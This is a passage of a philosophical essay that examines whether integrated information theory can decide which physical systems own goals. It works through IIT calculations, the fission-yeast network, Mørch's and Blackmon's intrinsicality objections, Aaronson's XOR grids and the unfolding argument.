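In the published version, Mayner and colleagues distinguish differentiation from indeterminism. Many small-scale arrangements can correspond to one large-scale state, so a group of nearly deterministic elements may still have several possible next states when described as a group. They also connect differentiation and specification with agency, taking the first as the availability of alternatives and the second as the ability to select one. This combination would be attractive for an account of goals, because something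 that aims at an outcome seems to need both alternatives and a way of favouring one. But −log₂ p measures only how uncertain the outcome is, and an outcome can be uncertain without the system having any control over it.

Some of the uncertainty may come from outside the system. For a single element over a single step, the theory holds the surroundings fixed in their current state. But for groups of elements over several steps, Mayner and colleagues count fluctuations from outside the group among the sources of its differentiation. They argue that what matters is how things stand at the level of the group. Yet differentiation was introduced to capture alternatives that the system supplies itself, and a group whose alternatives come from outside disturbances has not obviously supplied them.

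## When parts form one system with a border of its own

Strong constraint does not make a group of elements into one system. Consider a row of ten switches in which the first copies an outside signal and each of the others copies the one before it, all without error. The row's present state determines the next state of nine switches, and the outside signal determines that of the first. Under the measure of effects in the fourth version of integrated information theory, the row scores 9 ibits, compared with 2 for a pair of elements that copy each other perfectly. But the row is a feedforward network, so any border around it is arbitrary. Cutting the wire between the fifth and sixth switches would not change how the first five behave.

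Integrated information is how much of a system's constraint on itself is lost under the cut that reduces that constraint least. If some cut causes no loss, the value is zero, however strongly the elements constrain each other elsewhere.

### The steps of the calculation

In *System Integrated Information*, Marshall and colleagues give a procedure that both measures the unity of a set of elements and decides where its border lies:

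1. Choose a set of elements as a candidate system.
2. Treat all other elements as background. The simplest way is to hold them at their present states. Mayner and colleagues do this for effects, but for causes they average over the states the outside elements may have been in one step earlier, weighted by how probable each is given the present state of the whole network.
3. Find the past state and the next state that the candidate's present state most strongly favours, using the product of selectivity and informativeness.
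4. Divide the candidate into two or more parts, and cut each part's inputs, its outputs or both. An element at the receiving end of a cut connection gets a random signal instead of the sender's state. Do this in every permitted way.
5. For each cut, work out the loss for the favoured effect, p × log₂(p/p′), where p is the probability of the favoured state before the cut and p′ its probability afterwards. Work out the loss for the favoured cause in a similar way and keep the smaller of the two. Then find the cut with the smallest loss per connection. The total loss under that cut is the candidate's integrated information, φs.
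6. Repeat all this for every other candidate. The set with the highest value is a complex. Discard every candidate that shares an element with it, and look for the next highest among the rest.

Step 5 divides each cut's loss by the largest loss that cut could cause, because cutting more connections can usually do more damage. Comparing total losses directly would tend to favor cuts that separate a single element, even in a network whose two halves are obviously only weakly connected. Marshall and colleagues prove that the largest possible loss is 1 ibit for each connection the cut could sever, so the division puts large and small cuts on the same scale.

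### A loop and a chain

Suppose A and B each copy the other correctly nine times in ten, and both are on. The favoured next state is "on, on", which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If we cut the connection from A to B, B receives a random signal and is on half the time, so the probability falls to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The loss is 0.81 × log₂(0.81/0.45), or about 0.69 ibits. The loss for the cause is the same, because the transition table is symmetrical.

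Now suppose that A copies an outside sensor instead of B, again nine times in ten, and that the sensor is on. The probability of "on, on" is still 0.81, and cutting the connection from A to B still lowers it to 0.45. But the procedure also requires a cut from B to A, where there is no connection. This cut leaves the probability at 0.81, so the chain's integrated information is zero, because log₂(0.81/0.81) is zero. If the rules allowed only cuts in both directions at once, the chain would lose 0.69 and count as unified, even though B has no effect on A.

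The loop's figure of 0.69 is the loss from one cut, and the full search has to consider two others. Cutting the connection from B to A gives the same loss. Cutting both connections lowers the probability to 0.25, a loss of about 1.37, or 0.69 per connection, so all three cuts tie. Marshall and colleagues settle such ties in favour of the higher value, which would apparently make the result 1.37. In the 2025 revision, Mayner and colleagues added a rule that a system's integrated information cannot exceed its differentiation, here −log₂(0.81), so the result is about 0.30 however the tie is settled.

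Finding the border also requires scoring A and B separately. Neither affects its own next state, so each scores zero alone, and the pair is the complex.

### Where a larger network divides

In bigger networks, the weakest cut usually separates groups of elements that are only weakly connected to each other. Marshall and colleagues compared three networks of four noisy elements. When the connections were arranged symmetrically, the weakest cut removed 48% of the constraint that the network exerted on itself. When two tightly connected pairs had only weak links between them, it removed 21%. When three tightly connected elements were loosely connected to a fourth, it removed 10%.

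They then ran the full search on eight elements, which form 255 candidates. Five of these elements, A to E, had strong connections in a ring. F had a strong connection to itself, and G and H had strong connections to each other. Weak connections linked everything else. The search found three complexes, with integrated information in brackets: F alone (0.49), the ring of five (0.12), and the pair G and H (0.06). Starting with A and adding B, C and D in turn increases the amount of constraint each time, but integrated information stays low because one can always cut off the newest element without touching a strong connection. It rises sharply only when E completes the ring. Adding F, G or H then lowers it again, because only weak connections link them to the ring.

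So all eight elements influence each other, but they don't form a single system that could have its own goal. A value of 0.06 is enough to give a set a border, as long as no overlapping set has a higher one. If two overlapping candidates share the highest value, the procedure discards both, so in a very symmetrical network some elements that constrain each other could belong to no system.

### The border in a model of dividing yeast

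These networks were built to illustrate the measure. *How causal analysis can reveal autonomy in models of biological systems* (Marshall, Kim and colleagues, 2017) applies an earlier version of it to a network that other researchers had designed to describe part of a living cell. The earlier version lists all of a candidate's mechanisms, with the constraints each one exerts, and measures how much of that structure a cut would change. The result, written Φ, cannot be compared with values of φs.

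The network models how fission yeast controls its cell cycle, in which a cell grows, copies its DNA, grows further and divides. It has nine elements, each representing a regulatory protein that is either present or absent. Elements activate or inhibit one another, and each turns on if activation is stronger, turns off if inhibition is stronger, and stays as it is if the two are equal, although two elements have slightly different thresholds. From the right starting point, the network passes through nine states that match the phases of the real cycle, then stops changing. To begin another cycle, something outside the network has to switch on an element called SK.

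SK sends signals to the others but receives none, so it can't be part of an integrated system. The remaining eight elements have a Φ of 0.431 in the resting state, higher than that of any smaller set. Only four smaller sets have any integrated information. One of them, made up of Cdc2/13, Ste9 and Rum1, is a local peak with a Φ of 0.090, and a set of six is another, with a Φ of only 0.001.

The border around the eight elements also holds while the network is running. They form an integrated set, and a local peak of Φ, in eight of the nine states of the cycle. The exception is the second state, where Φ is undefined because only SK can bring that state about, leaving it with no possible cause among the eight elements. Across the other states, the border stays the same even though the number of combinations of elements that act as mechanisms varies between 10 and 111. In a state outside the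 normal cycle, with only SK on, the only peak is a set of six elements, so the wiring alone does not determine the border.

The researchers also analysed the network's backbone, the smallest set of connections that produces the same nine states in the same order. The backbone as a whole has a Φ of zero. Its largest integrated part has six elements, is a local peak in only three of the eight states, and has no mechanisms of more than one element. As with the animats, two networks can do the same job even though only one is unified. But these two networks match only on the normal sequence. The extra connections in the full network make it more robust, meaning that more starting states lead to the proper resting state, so an observer who disturbed both networks could probably tell them apart.

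Marshall and colleagues infer that the full network is "causally autonomous", with borders that it defines and maintains itself. Part of their evidence concerns four elements that, according to earlier work, an experimenter can use to steer the network. Holding these four at their resting values makes all 512 possible states lead to the resting state, instead of the usual 378. The four don't form a joint mechanism. They are mostly acted on, since 42 of the network's 49 mechanisms in the resting state constrain the future of at least one of them, while 30 constrain at least one of the other four elements. Cdc2/13, Ste9 and Rum1 do form a joint mechanism, and the next state it makes most probable for the four control elements is their resting values. The network thus does to itself something like what the experimenter did from outside. This isn't very surprising, because the researchers analysed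 the network at rest, and a network at rest stays there, but the analysis does identify which elements jointly hold it there. The researchers therefore predicted that disabling all three genes in real yeast would have a larger effect than the sum of the effects of disabling each.

The model supports the claim that the border is self-defined better than the claim that it is self-maintained. The procedure found the border without anyone specifying it in advance, but it searched only the nine elements the modellers had included. SK falls outside the border because they gave it no inputs. Marshall and colleagues call the model a coarse picture of one part of the cell. It leaves out the cell membrane, and they accept that a fuller model might show the membrane to be a helpful background condition rather than part of the system. The border persists through the normal cycle, but the connections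 that produce it are fixed by assumption, and nothing in the model builds, repairs or replaces them.

The numbers are also uncertain, because the earlier version of the theory often does not determine a single value. Hanson and Walker, who also co-wrote the yeast study, showed this in *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory* (2023). For each mechanism, the calculation selects the elements that the mechanism constrains most irreducibly, but several selections often tie, and the standard software just picks one. When Hanson and Walker followed up every tied selection for the set of three elements, they found 244 equally valid values, ranging from 0 to 0.83, instead of the single value of 0.090. The top of that range is well above the 0.431 published for all eight elements, so a different choice among ties might move the border. The larger sets were too big for them to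 check, but they expected similar results.

The fourth version avoids this source of ties because φs depends on the probability of one state of the whole candidate rather than on a list of mechanisms. But the 2025 revision gives every deterministic network a value of zero, so the yeast model, which is deterministic, has no border when analyzed element by element. Adding noise or describing the elements in groups could restore a border, but its position would have to be worked out again.

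### A border that depends on what lies outside it

Even if the value is well defined, the last step of the procedure raises a problem, because a candidate counts as a complex only if its value is higher than that of every set that overlaps it. Mørch (2019), in *Is Consciousness Intrinsic?*, calls this the intrinsicality problem. An intrinsic property of a thing may have outside causes, but having the property does not consist in anything about other things. A person's height is intrinsic, but being the tallest person in the room is not, because it can change when someone taller walks in. Being a complex seems not to be intrinsic for the same reason, since it involves a comparison with other sets.

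Mørch raised this as a problem about consciousness, which the theory identifies with having the most integrated information. One example is a grid of connected brains. The integrated information of a suitable grid grows with the number of its elements, so if people kept adding brains, the grid would eventually have more than any brain in it. Every brain would then stop being a complex at the same moment, even those too far away for the last addition to have affected them yet. Giulio Tononi replied that noise in the connections would eventually stop the growth. Mørch answers that a grid without noise still seems possible in principle, and that grids of simpler elements could have more integrated information than those elements even in practice.

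Cea, Negro and Signorelli (2024), in *Only consciousness truly exists?*, work out a much smaller case. Element A has connections in both directions with B and with C. At first the pair AB has a φs of 0.32 and the pair AC has 0.28, so AB is the complex. Then they switch C on and give it a connection to itself, without changing A, B or the connections between them. AC now has 0.30 and AB has 0.29, so AB is no longer a complex.

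But the comparison with AC only partly explains this result, because AB would still have won if it had kept its original value of 0.32. Its value fell because C sends signals to A, so C's state is part of the background in the calculation for AB. An ordinary causal influence therefore contributed to the result, and nobody denies that outside causes can affect a system.

Blackmon (2021) separates the two with an argument in *Integrated Information Theory, Intrinsicality, and Overlapping Conscious Systems*. Suppose S is part of a larger complex, so it isn't a complex itself. Suppose also that there is an exact physical copy of S, and that simple devices replace the rest of the larger system, sending the copy the same signals at the same times on a fixed schedule. S and the copy have the same parts, internal connections, state and inputs. Yet the copy can be a complex, because no set that overlaps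 it has more integrated information, while S cannot.

If a goal needs an owner with a border of its own, the copy could have a goal and S could not. This is awkward for Larissa Albantakis's argument about the animats, in which she looked for a border that elements create through their effects on each other. The elements of S affect each other exactly as the elements of the copy do. Albantakis could reply that the larger system's border comes from the mutual effects of its elements, and that S lacks a border because its own elements take part in those effects. That is a reasonable answer, but it means that whether S has a border depends on its surroundings as well as on S itself.

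Cea and colleagues expect the theory's defenders to reply that they use "intrinsic" differently, to mean that a system exists for itself, which doesn't require independence from everything else. This settles the dispute over the word. It also helps separate whether a border is independent of observers from whether we can find it by looking only inside the system, both of which an account of goals might want. The border of a complex doesn't depend on an observer's interests, because what overlaps with S, and how strongly it is integrated, are facts whether or not anybody looks. But the intrinsicality problem shows that we can't tell whether a system has such a border by looking only inside it.

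### Whether a form could fix the border

Mørch argues that almost any theory of consciousness faces a similar choice, because it cannot hold all at once that consciousness is intrinsic, that conscious systems never overlap, and that consciousness consists of more fundamental properties. Mørch suggests that integrated information theory would do best to give up the third claim. Blackmon replies that this does not remove the dependence on comparison, because S and its copy would still differ in whether they were conscious. The suggestion helps even less with a causal border, because the border is just the result of comparing sets, with nothing further that could be more than its parts.

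Sánchez-Cañizares (2021), in *Formal causation in integrated information theory*, proposes adding formal causation as the criterion for what counts as an individual. He draws on hylomorphism, the view going back to Aristotle that a thing consists of matter and a form that organises it. The form is a cause because it makes the matter into one thing of a certain kind, which is different from pushing the matter around. On his proposal, having the most integrated information is still necessary for consciousness, but no longer sufficient.

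The proposal correctly identifies what is missing, since the intrinsicality problem is about what makes something an individual. But keeping the maximum as a necessary condition brings the problem back. Blackmon points out that if S must be a maximum to be conscious, then whether it could be conscious still depends on a comparison with its surroundings. The same is true of goals, so whatever form S has, it could not own a goal even though its copy could.

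A defender of forms might say that S and its copy have different forms. When S becomes part of a larger whole, the form of the whole replaces that of S, and S stops being a separate thing. That would explain why only the larger system counts, but it makes having a form depend on the surroundings too. If S instead has its form whatever surrounds it, then S is an individual without being a maximum, and it is unclear why it should need to be one. To be useful, this second version would also need a way to tell which sets of elements have a form without calculating which has the most integrated information.

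### Letting systems overlap

Blackmon proposes dropping the rule that overlapping systems exclude each other. S and its copy would then have the same status, provided we also accept that the background can affect how integrated a system is.

The main reason for the rule is that every experience is definite, as Albantakis and colleagues argue. Someone sees the whole visual scene, not just its left half, and does not also see the wall behind their head. They infer that whatever has the experience must be one definite set of elements. This may be a good reason in a theory of consciousness, but it gives no reason to think that goals have only one owner. Tononi also defends the rule as simpler, because it avoids many overlapping systems that would make no further difference. Blackmon replies that the rule reduces the number of systems only by dividing physically identical things into those that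 count and those that do not.

Overlap is also less strange for goals than for consciousness. People say that a football club wants to win the league and that each of its players does too. Without the rule, all five sets with a positive Φ in the yeast model would become possible owners, including the eight-element network and the group of three inside it. Attributing a particular goal to the larger or the smaller set would then require another reason. The whole animat would still not be an owner, because its sensors and motors rule it out before it is compared with other sets.

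## Systems that pass the test though they seem to have no goals

The search for complexes can identify a system as the owner of goals even when it seems to have none. The smallest such system is a single on-off unit, which has a small positive value under the 2025 revision of integrated information theory if it sometimes switches at random. A thermostat's switch would therefore pass the test if wear made it unreliable.

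This is also hard to reconcile with what Larissa Albantakis told a reader of her essay in 2017. She said that noise comes "literally out of nowhere", not from within a system, and that a system's causal power falls as noise increases. On that view, wear could not give a switch a perspective it lacked when new.

One could reply that a tiny value means only a tiny degree of whatever the value measures. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the theory's best-known critic on this point, accepts that reply. In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* (2014), he writes that it would be fine for a theory to count very simple systems as slightly conscious. He objects instead that some very simple systems have values far above any brain's.

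### How simple gates reach high values

Aaronson used an older definition of integrated information, Φ, which scores each way of cutting a system in two by how much the two sides depend on each other. To score a cut between groups A and B, one holds B's present state fixed, sets A's at random, and measures in bits how much B's next state varies. One then does the same in the other direction and adds the two results. Because a small group cannot vary much, one divides the sum by the number of elements in the smaller group. The cut with the lowest result is the weakest, and Φ is its sum before the division.

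A high Φ therefore requires a rule that makes every group of elements depend on the rest as much as its size allows. Evaluating a polynomial does this. Suppose one element holds a number a and another holds b, both from 0 to 4, and arithmetic wraps around after 4, so 4 + 1 = 0. At each step the first element changes to a + b and the second to a + 2b, which are the values of the polynomial a + bx at x = 1 and x = 2. If we fix b and draw a at random, the second element is equally likely to take any of the five values next. So is the first element if we fix a and draw b at random. Each direction of influence contributes log₂(5), or 2.32 bits, and the total of 4.64 bits is as much as two such elements can hold. If each element kept its own number, neither direction would contribute anything.

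Aaronson's system does the same with n elements and a prime number far larger than n in place of five. Every cut then has the same score after the division, so the definition does not determine which cut to use. He breaks the tie by computing only half of the polynomial's values and storing each one twice, which makes Φ equal to half the information the system can hold. He points out that this raises Φ by making the system less integrated, and takes this as a sign that the measure is unstable. He argues that with about 10¹⁴ elements, Φ would exceed any plausible limit for a human brain. Yet the system only does the kind of calculation that CD players use to correct errors.

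As first described, this calculation runs once from inputs to outputs, so it has no loops. Aaronson adds loops by feeding each result back in as the next input, which he says should leave the value the same.

A system can also pass the test without a connection between every pair of elements. In an expander graph, each gate has few wires, sometimes only three, but following the wires out from any group of gates leads to a larger group and eventually to the whole network. Cutting the network in two therefore severs many wires relative to the number of gates on the smaller side. At each point Aaronson places an XOR gate, which switches on if an odd number of its inputs are on. Changing one input of an XOR gate always changes its output, whereas an AND gate with one input off stays off whatever its other inputs are. A reader objected that large expanders need more wiring than physical space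 allows. Aaronson answered that the brain has the same problem, and that the white matter in its middle is mostly wiring.

### Tononi's reply

Giulio Tononi accepted the result and, according to Aaronson's reply, *Giulio Tononi and Me* (2014), wrote that even a flat square grid of XOR gates would be conscious if it were large enough. Φ for such a grid grows roughly with the number of links severed by cutting it in half, which is about the square root of the number of gates, or a thousand links for a million gates. Aaronson notes that a line of gates would have almost no integrated information, because cutting one link divides it, however long it is.

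Tononi begins his defence by arguing that common sense is unreliable, since for centuries it led people to believe that the Sun went round the Earth. Tononi and Koch (2015) also note that people become less confident about attributing consciousness to infants, to patients with severe brain injuries and to animals unlike themselves. Aaronson replies that we have to calibrate any definition of consciousness on clear cases, such as an awake person and a wall, before trusting it on hard ones. If a new thermometer showed boiling water as colder than ice, we would replace the thermometer.

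A reader named Adam McKenty answered with a different story about heat, in which people can feel heat only in one electric kettle. They would probably conclude that a frying pan cannot be hot, because it has no wire and no switch. Each of us observes consciousness directly only in ourselves, so our confidence that walls are not conscious may be no better founded. This is a good reply about consciousness, but whether it also applies to goals depends on what a goal is. If goals are patterns in behaviour, as Daniel Dennett held, we have observed many of them, and a grid that only combines bits clearly has none. Albantakis's view is closer to McKenty's. She writes that we know from our own experience what it is to have goals, and that the animats seem to act with intention because of something in us, not in them.

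Tononi also cites evidence from the brain. The cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons and the cerebral cortex about 16 billion, but the cerebellum lacks sideways connections between its modules, and removing it hardly affects consciousness. Aaronson objects that Tononi cannot treat it as established that the cerebellum isn't conscious while refusing to treat it as established that the grid isn't. Another reader, Matt, pointed out that the evidence concerns only the consciousness a person can report, and that a theory can be right about where in the brain that consciousness is located whether or not the cerebellum has a separate one. On this reading the evidence can still support the theory, but it has little bearing on whether grids are conscious.

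The theory's postulates were meant to provide independent support, but Aaronson could not see how they lead to this particular formula, and he took its repeated revisions as a sign that they don't. Barbosa and colleagues later answered part of this complaint by deriving the theory's measure of information from stated properties. The revisions have continued, however. The latest version's formulas imply that a million on-off elements can have at most about 16 ibits of intrinsic information, compared with a million under the 2022 version. A grid of perfectly reliable gates also now scores zero, like every other deterministic network. But real gates sometimes fail, and a grid with a little noise can still pass.

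Tononi's most unusual argument starts from the experience of looking at a blank wall. The experience contains many locations, each at some distance and in some direction from the others, even though it seems empty. He argues that something physical must specify these relations, and that the mechanisms of a grid could do so. Aaronson answers that a rope also looks ordered from one end to the other, yet under Tononi's theory a line of gates has no experience.

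Even if this argument works for experience, it does not show that a grid has goals, because seeing where points lie does not involve wanting anything. A reader who signed as Will, defending Tononi, similarly said that a grid might experience space without being able to feel pain or having any of the marks of an agent. Sid K asked what such an experience would explain, since it would not change how anyone should treat the grid or what anyone should expect it to do. In a later post, Aaronson said he objects less to the theory finding consciousness in simple things than to how it ranks them. If goals were ranked in a similar way, a large enough grid would rank above a thirsty dog.

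### Which claim the grid refutes

Whether that ranking follows depends on what integration is supposed to establish. Writers on the theory make several claims that are easy to run together:

| Claim | Who makes it | Effect of the grid |
|---|---|---|
| High integrated information is enough for a high degree of consciousness | Tononi | A counterexample, unless one accepts that grids are conscious |
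| Having more integrated information than any overlapping set is enough to be a system with its own border | Albantakis; Marshall and colleagues | Depends on how much "its own perspective" means |
| Integrated information is enough for having goals | None of these authors | A counterexample, if the grid has no goals |
| A system needs integrated information to have goals of its own | Albantakis | None |

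The essay on the animats presents its conditions for autonomy and meaning as necessary. Albantakis used the same reasoning when she compared her argument with John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who follows a rulebook gives correct answers in Chinese without understanding any of it. She wrote that the animat without a core contains no system that could understand anything, while the animat with a core at least forms a minimal system. Aaronson's view of consciousness is compatible with this, since he allows that a large Φ may be one of many necessary conditions and denies only that it is sufficient. The grid does not refute a necessary condition, because it is integrated but seems to have no goals, and a counterexample would have to have goals without integration.

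The claim about borders is harder to judge. If a perspective is only what a system's own parts can make a difference to, the grid unsurprisingly has one. Its gates constrain each other, and any cut through the middle would substantially disrupt those constraints. But Albantakis argues that goals require a unified system because a goal has to matter to something. That is plausible if a perspective involves someone to whom things can matter. It is much less obvious that a sheet of XOR gates has a perspective in this sense, since it has the required unity and still nothing seems to matter to it. Albantakis therefore needs the weaker sense of "perspective" to make the grid harmless and the stronger one to make the unity requirement persuasive. To keep both, she would have to show that causal unity contributes something to mattering, even if other things are also needed.

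In *Integrated Information Theory doesn't seem to get integrated information right* (2024), the philosopher Alexander Pruss separates the claim that Φ measures integration from the claim that integrated systems are conscious, and argues that the first is false. If he is right, the grid may show only that Φ is a bad measure, and a better one might give the grid a low value. Aaronson's trick of storing values twice supports this suspicion, because it gave his system a definite high Φ while reducing its integration. But a better measure might not exclude expanders, whose parts depend on each other in any ordinary sense.

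### Why integration and not falling entropy

If high integration is so easy to achieve, why prefer it to a simpler physical sign of goals? A reader named Tommaso raised this question with Albantakis, asking in what sense her measures were more internal than "the plain detection of a local entropy decrease". He was almost certainly Tommaso Bolognesi, a computer scientist formerly at the Italian National Research Council. Bolognesi's essay from the same contest, *The Man in a Tailcoat* (2018), has an appendix comparing two measures of entropy, and the Wolfram Physics Project lists integrated information theory among his research areas.

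Inés Samengo, another entrant in the essay contest run by the institute FQXi, based her account of goals on entropy, here meaning the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify a system's state. In the FQXi discussion of her essay, she gives the example of a bacterium that arranges scattered molecules into orderly DNA no matter where they start. Many possible beginnings lead to one kind of ending, so entropy falls, and an observer can usefully describe the bacterium as aiming at that ending. Samengo accepts that agency appears only if one chooses the right subsystem, but adds that this subsystem exists in nature even if nobody picks it out.

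Albantakis replied that her analysis gives more than a quantity. It first determines whether there is a system at all, then lists the mechanisms by which the system constrains its own past and future. The list shows what matters to the system and what cannot matter because the system has no mechanism to detect it.

The two criteria can give opposite results for two-element networks. If all four starting states are equally likely, the entropy of the network whose elements are always on falls from 2 bits to 0 in one step, because every starting state leads to "on, on". The network seems to pursue that state perfectly, yet neither element has any effect on itself or the other. When the elements instead copy each other correctly nine times in ten, four equally likely states remain equally likely, so entropy does not fall. But these elements constrain each other, and their integrated information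 is about 0.30 even under the 2025 revision. A fall in entropy therefore does not reveal whether the parts of a system caused it, which is what Albantakis wants to know.

Her answer is more convincing about what cannot matter to a system than about what does. A thermostat's switch has no mechanism that responds to humidity, so humidity cannot matter to it, but having one that responds to temperature does not alone show that temperature matters to it. The grid's list would be enormous, and every item would concern whether an odd or even number of gates was on. We can't say why this is not a list of goals without knowing what a mechanism for a goal would look like. Albantakis told Bolognesi that her group was still working out how meaning could arise from such a structure.

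### What could be added to integration

Albantakis requires an enormous number of mechanisms for goals, which rules out the single unit and both animats but not the grid. According to Tononi's argument from the blank wall, a grid has enough mechanisms to specify every position and distance in a flat space. A larger grid would have more, so a big enough one could probably meet any minimum. To exclude the grid, the requirement would have to cover what the mechanisms do as well as how many there are.

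Memory is another candidate. Albantakis told Bolognesi that a choice based on memory counts as autonomous, because current sensory input does not fully determine it. She pointed to a trial in which an animat follows a block, turns away from it and then follows it again. But memory is easy to find if it only means that the present state depends on past ones. In Aaronson's original polynomial system, before he stored any values twice, each state could have come from only one previous state, so the present state preserves the whole past. The system cannot act on this memory, however. A useful condition would require memory to guide action, and a grid without sensors or motors would fail it.

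The mathematician Timothy Gowers suggested a third addition in a comment on Aaronson's post. He thought a theory of consciousness should include self-reflection, roughly meaning a higher-level process that can interrupt an automatic one, perhaps with further levels above it. He said he was not proposing a numerical measure. A uniform grid has no such levels. A similar condition might make sense for goals, since an agent with several aims sometimes has to stop pursuing one of them.

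Albantakis also expects evolution to make an agent's causal structure match that of its environment. Requiring this match would exclude a grid that has no environment, but she presents it as a likely product of evolution, not as a condition for having goals. Her essay sets no threshold for the number of mechanisms, the amount of memory or the closeness of the match.

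## Systems that fail the test though they seem to have goals

The requirement of integration would fail if some system had goals without it. In *The Unfolding Argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) describe a way to produce any number of candidates. For every network with loops, there is a feedforward network with zero integrated information that gives the same outputs for the same inputs over a limited time. They were attacking theories that equate consciousness with a kind of causal structure, but their method works for any behaviour, including a thirsty dog's search for water.

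### Unrolling a loop

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) gives the example of a network with two elements, A and B, that receives a signal from outside. At each step, A copies B's previous state, and B switches on if exactly one of A and the signal was on. A's state is the output. If both elements start off, A repeats the signal from two steps earlier at steps 2 and 3, so the network has to store it.

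To unroll the network over three steps, we build a separate copy of A and B for each moment. A1 copies B0, B1 compares A0 with the first signal, A2 copies B1, and so on up to A3 and B3. Each copy takes on its value once and then keeps it. If the signal is on, then off, then on, the two devices go through the same values:

| Step | Signal | A and B in the loop | Elements with these values in the chain |
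|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | on | off, off | A0, B0 |
| 1 | off | off, on | A1, B1 |
| 2 | on | on, off | A2, B2 |
| 3 | (none needed) | off, off | A3, B3 |

The outputs also match for every other series of signals. In the loop, A and B affect each other, so they form a unified system under the 2022 version of integrated information theory. In the chain, no element affects an earlier one, so the chain as a whole has no integrated information.

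The chain needs eight elements where the loop needs two, and a fourth step would require two more. To replace an animal's brain that updated every millisecond for ten years, a chain would need over 300 billion copies of that brain. Doerig and colleagues accept that this is impractical, and think brains have loops because they have to fit inside a skull. They also describe a smaller case, in which a surgeon replaces the part of someone's brain that processes sound with a feedforward implant. The implant responds to incoming nerve signals with the same outgoing signals as the original tissue, so the person says the same things about what they hear. A similar implant could replace whatever part of a dog's brain registers thirst, and the dog would still go to its water bowl.

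One can also raise a feedforward network's Φ as high as one likes without changing its output. To do this, one inserts a highly integrated device, such as Scott Aaronson's polynomial system, and then adds layers that undo its effect. A thermostat could therefore contain a large integrated core that made no difference to the room's temperature.

### What the chain threatens

Doerig and colleagues conclude that theories of this kind are either false or unscientific. Scientists who study consciousness rely on what people report, and a loop and the chain it unrolls into produce identical reports. Scientists also can't assume in advance that a certain kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because they are trying to find out how the two are connected. If the chain is conscious, loops aren't necessary for consciousness and the theories are false. The theories are unscientific if they imply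 that the chain isn't conscious, because no experiment could support that claim.

The argument is a problem for attempts to test such a theory by behaviour, but it doesn't show that the loop and the chain are causally alike. Kanai and Ma point out that B can be held on for the whole run by acting on a single element in the loop, whereas the chain would require holding B0, B1, B2 and B3. Anyone who could open the devices could therefore tell them apart. The difference is smaller than it sounds, though, because switching B once at step 1 has an exact counterpart in the chain. Switching B1 gives the same later outputs. The chain only lacks a part that stays in place from one step to the next and keeps affecting the others.

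A lasting goal may not need a lasting part, just as a message stays the same when people copy it from one page to another. Someone could argue that it does need one, because thirst lasts until the dog drinks. A loop contains something that could carry the thirst all that time, whereas each part of the chain carries it only for a moment.

SelfAwarePatterns' *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020) summarises a different reply from defenders of integrated information theory. They think we can fairly use what we know about the inside of the human brain to assess other systems. They also object that the unfolding argument assumes the functionalist view it is supposed to support, since it treats systems as indistinguishable when they might differ in consciousness.

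The first part of this reply has a practical precedent. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) describes a clinical index that doctors obtain by sending a magnetic pulse into the brain and recording the electrical response. The index reliably separates conscious from unconscious states across sleep, anaesthesia and brain injury. One could calibrate a measure of this kind on people who can report their experience, then use it on those who can't. Doerig and colleagues answer that integration may be a good marker of consciousness in brains simply because it is an efficient way to process information in a small space. That reason does not apply to an unrolled chain, so we could not rely on success with patients to judge whether one is conscious.

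*Falsification and consciousness* (Kleiner and Hoel, 2020) shows that the difficulty is much more general. Testing a theory of consciousness means comparing the experience it predicts from a system's internal workings with the experience an investigator infers from reports or behaviour. If the internal workings can change while the reports stay the same, the prediction and the inference will disagree in some cases. This threatens nearly every theory, whether or not it involves loops. But if a theory ties its predictions so closely to reports that the two can never disagree, no experiment could refute it.

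The same dilemma applies to goals, and it weakens the charge against Larissa Albantakis in particular, because her requirement and the view she rejects are both hard to test. If goals are just patterns in behaviour, no observation could reveal a system that behaves as if it had a goal but lacks one.

A more damaging objection draws on *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, in which Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) argue that if consciousness can vary without any effect on what people report, we can't trust reports of experience. Yet integrated information theory takes its starting points from such reports. Albantakis similarly says that we know from our own experience what it is to have goals. An unrolled copy of any of us would say the same, and by her criterion it would be wrong. She can still maintain that we are in a position to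 know and the copy is not, but what we say is not evidence of the difference.

### The same states with different wiring

The chain's extra elements might seem to explain why it fails, but a network can lose its unity without gaining any. Hanson and Walker (2019), in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, discuss feedforward systems whose states match those of an integrated system one to one and follow each other in the same order. The network whose two elements copy each other has a close relative of this kind. Let C be on whenever A is on, and let D be on whenever A and B differ:

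| A and B now | A and B next | C and D now | C and D next |
|---|---|---|---|
| off, off | off, off | off, off | off, off |
| off, on | on, off | off, on | on, on |
| on, off | off, on | on, on | off, on |
| on, on | on, on | on, off | on, off |

In a device built from C and D, D always keeps its state, and C switches at every step if D is on and otherwise stays as it is. D affects C, but C never affects D, so the device has no integrated information. The device built from A and B does have it, although the two devices pass through matching states.

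Albantakis and colleagues present three networks of three elements that also share one pattern of transitions. The measure of unity, φs, is 2 ibits for the first two networks and zero for the third. In this version of the theory, Φ is the sum of the values for a complex's mechanisms and for the ways their causes and effects overlap. It is 21.01 ibits for the first network and 3.64 for the second. Albantakis and colleagues conclude that systems can be equivalent in what they do and still differ in what they are. Hanson and Walker conclude the opposite, that a measure of consciousness should give the same value to any two systems with the same pattern of transitions.

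The dispute depends on whether the division into elements is a real feature of a system. There is a good reason to think it is. If A and B are physical switches, one can flip A without touching B, and doing so changes both C and D. The description in terms of A and B therefore matches what one can change separately, and the description in terms of C and D doesn't. In a device whose switches are C and D, the reverse is true. So Albantakis is right that the devices differ physically. But it remains unclear why this difference should decide whether a goal has an owner, since both devices would respond to their surroundings in the same way if connected to suitable sensors and motors.

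### Agents that leave nothing to chance

Even the animat with mutual loops fails under the 2025 revision, which gives every deterministic network a value of zero. Mayner and colleagues don't mention the animats, but the result follows from their formula.

With its surroundings fixed, any part of a deterministic network has only one possible next state, so its differentiation for effects is zero. More than one past state may still lead to its current state. In the network whose two elements compute AND, three different past states lead to "off, off", so differentiation for causes is log₂(3), or about 1.58 ibits. A candidate's score is the smaller of the two values, so every candidate in both animats scores zero.

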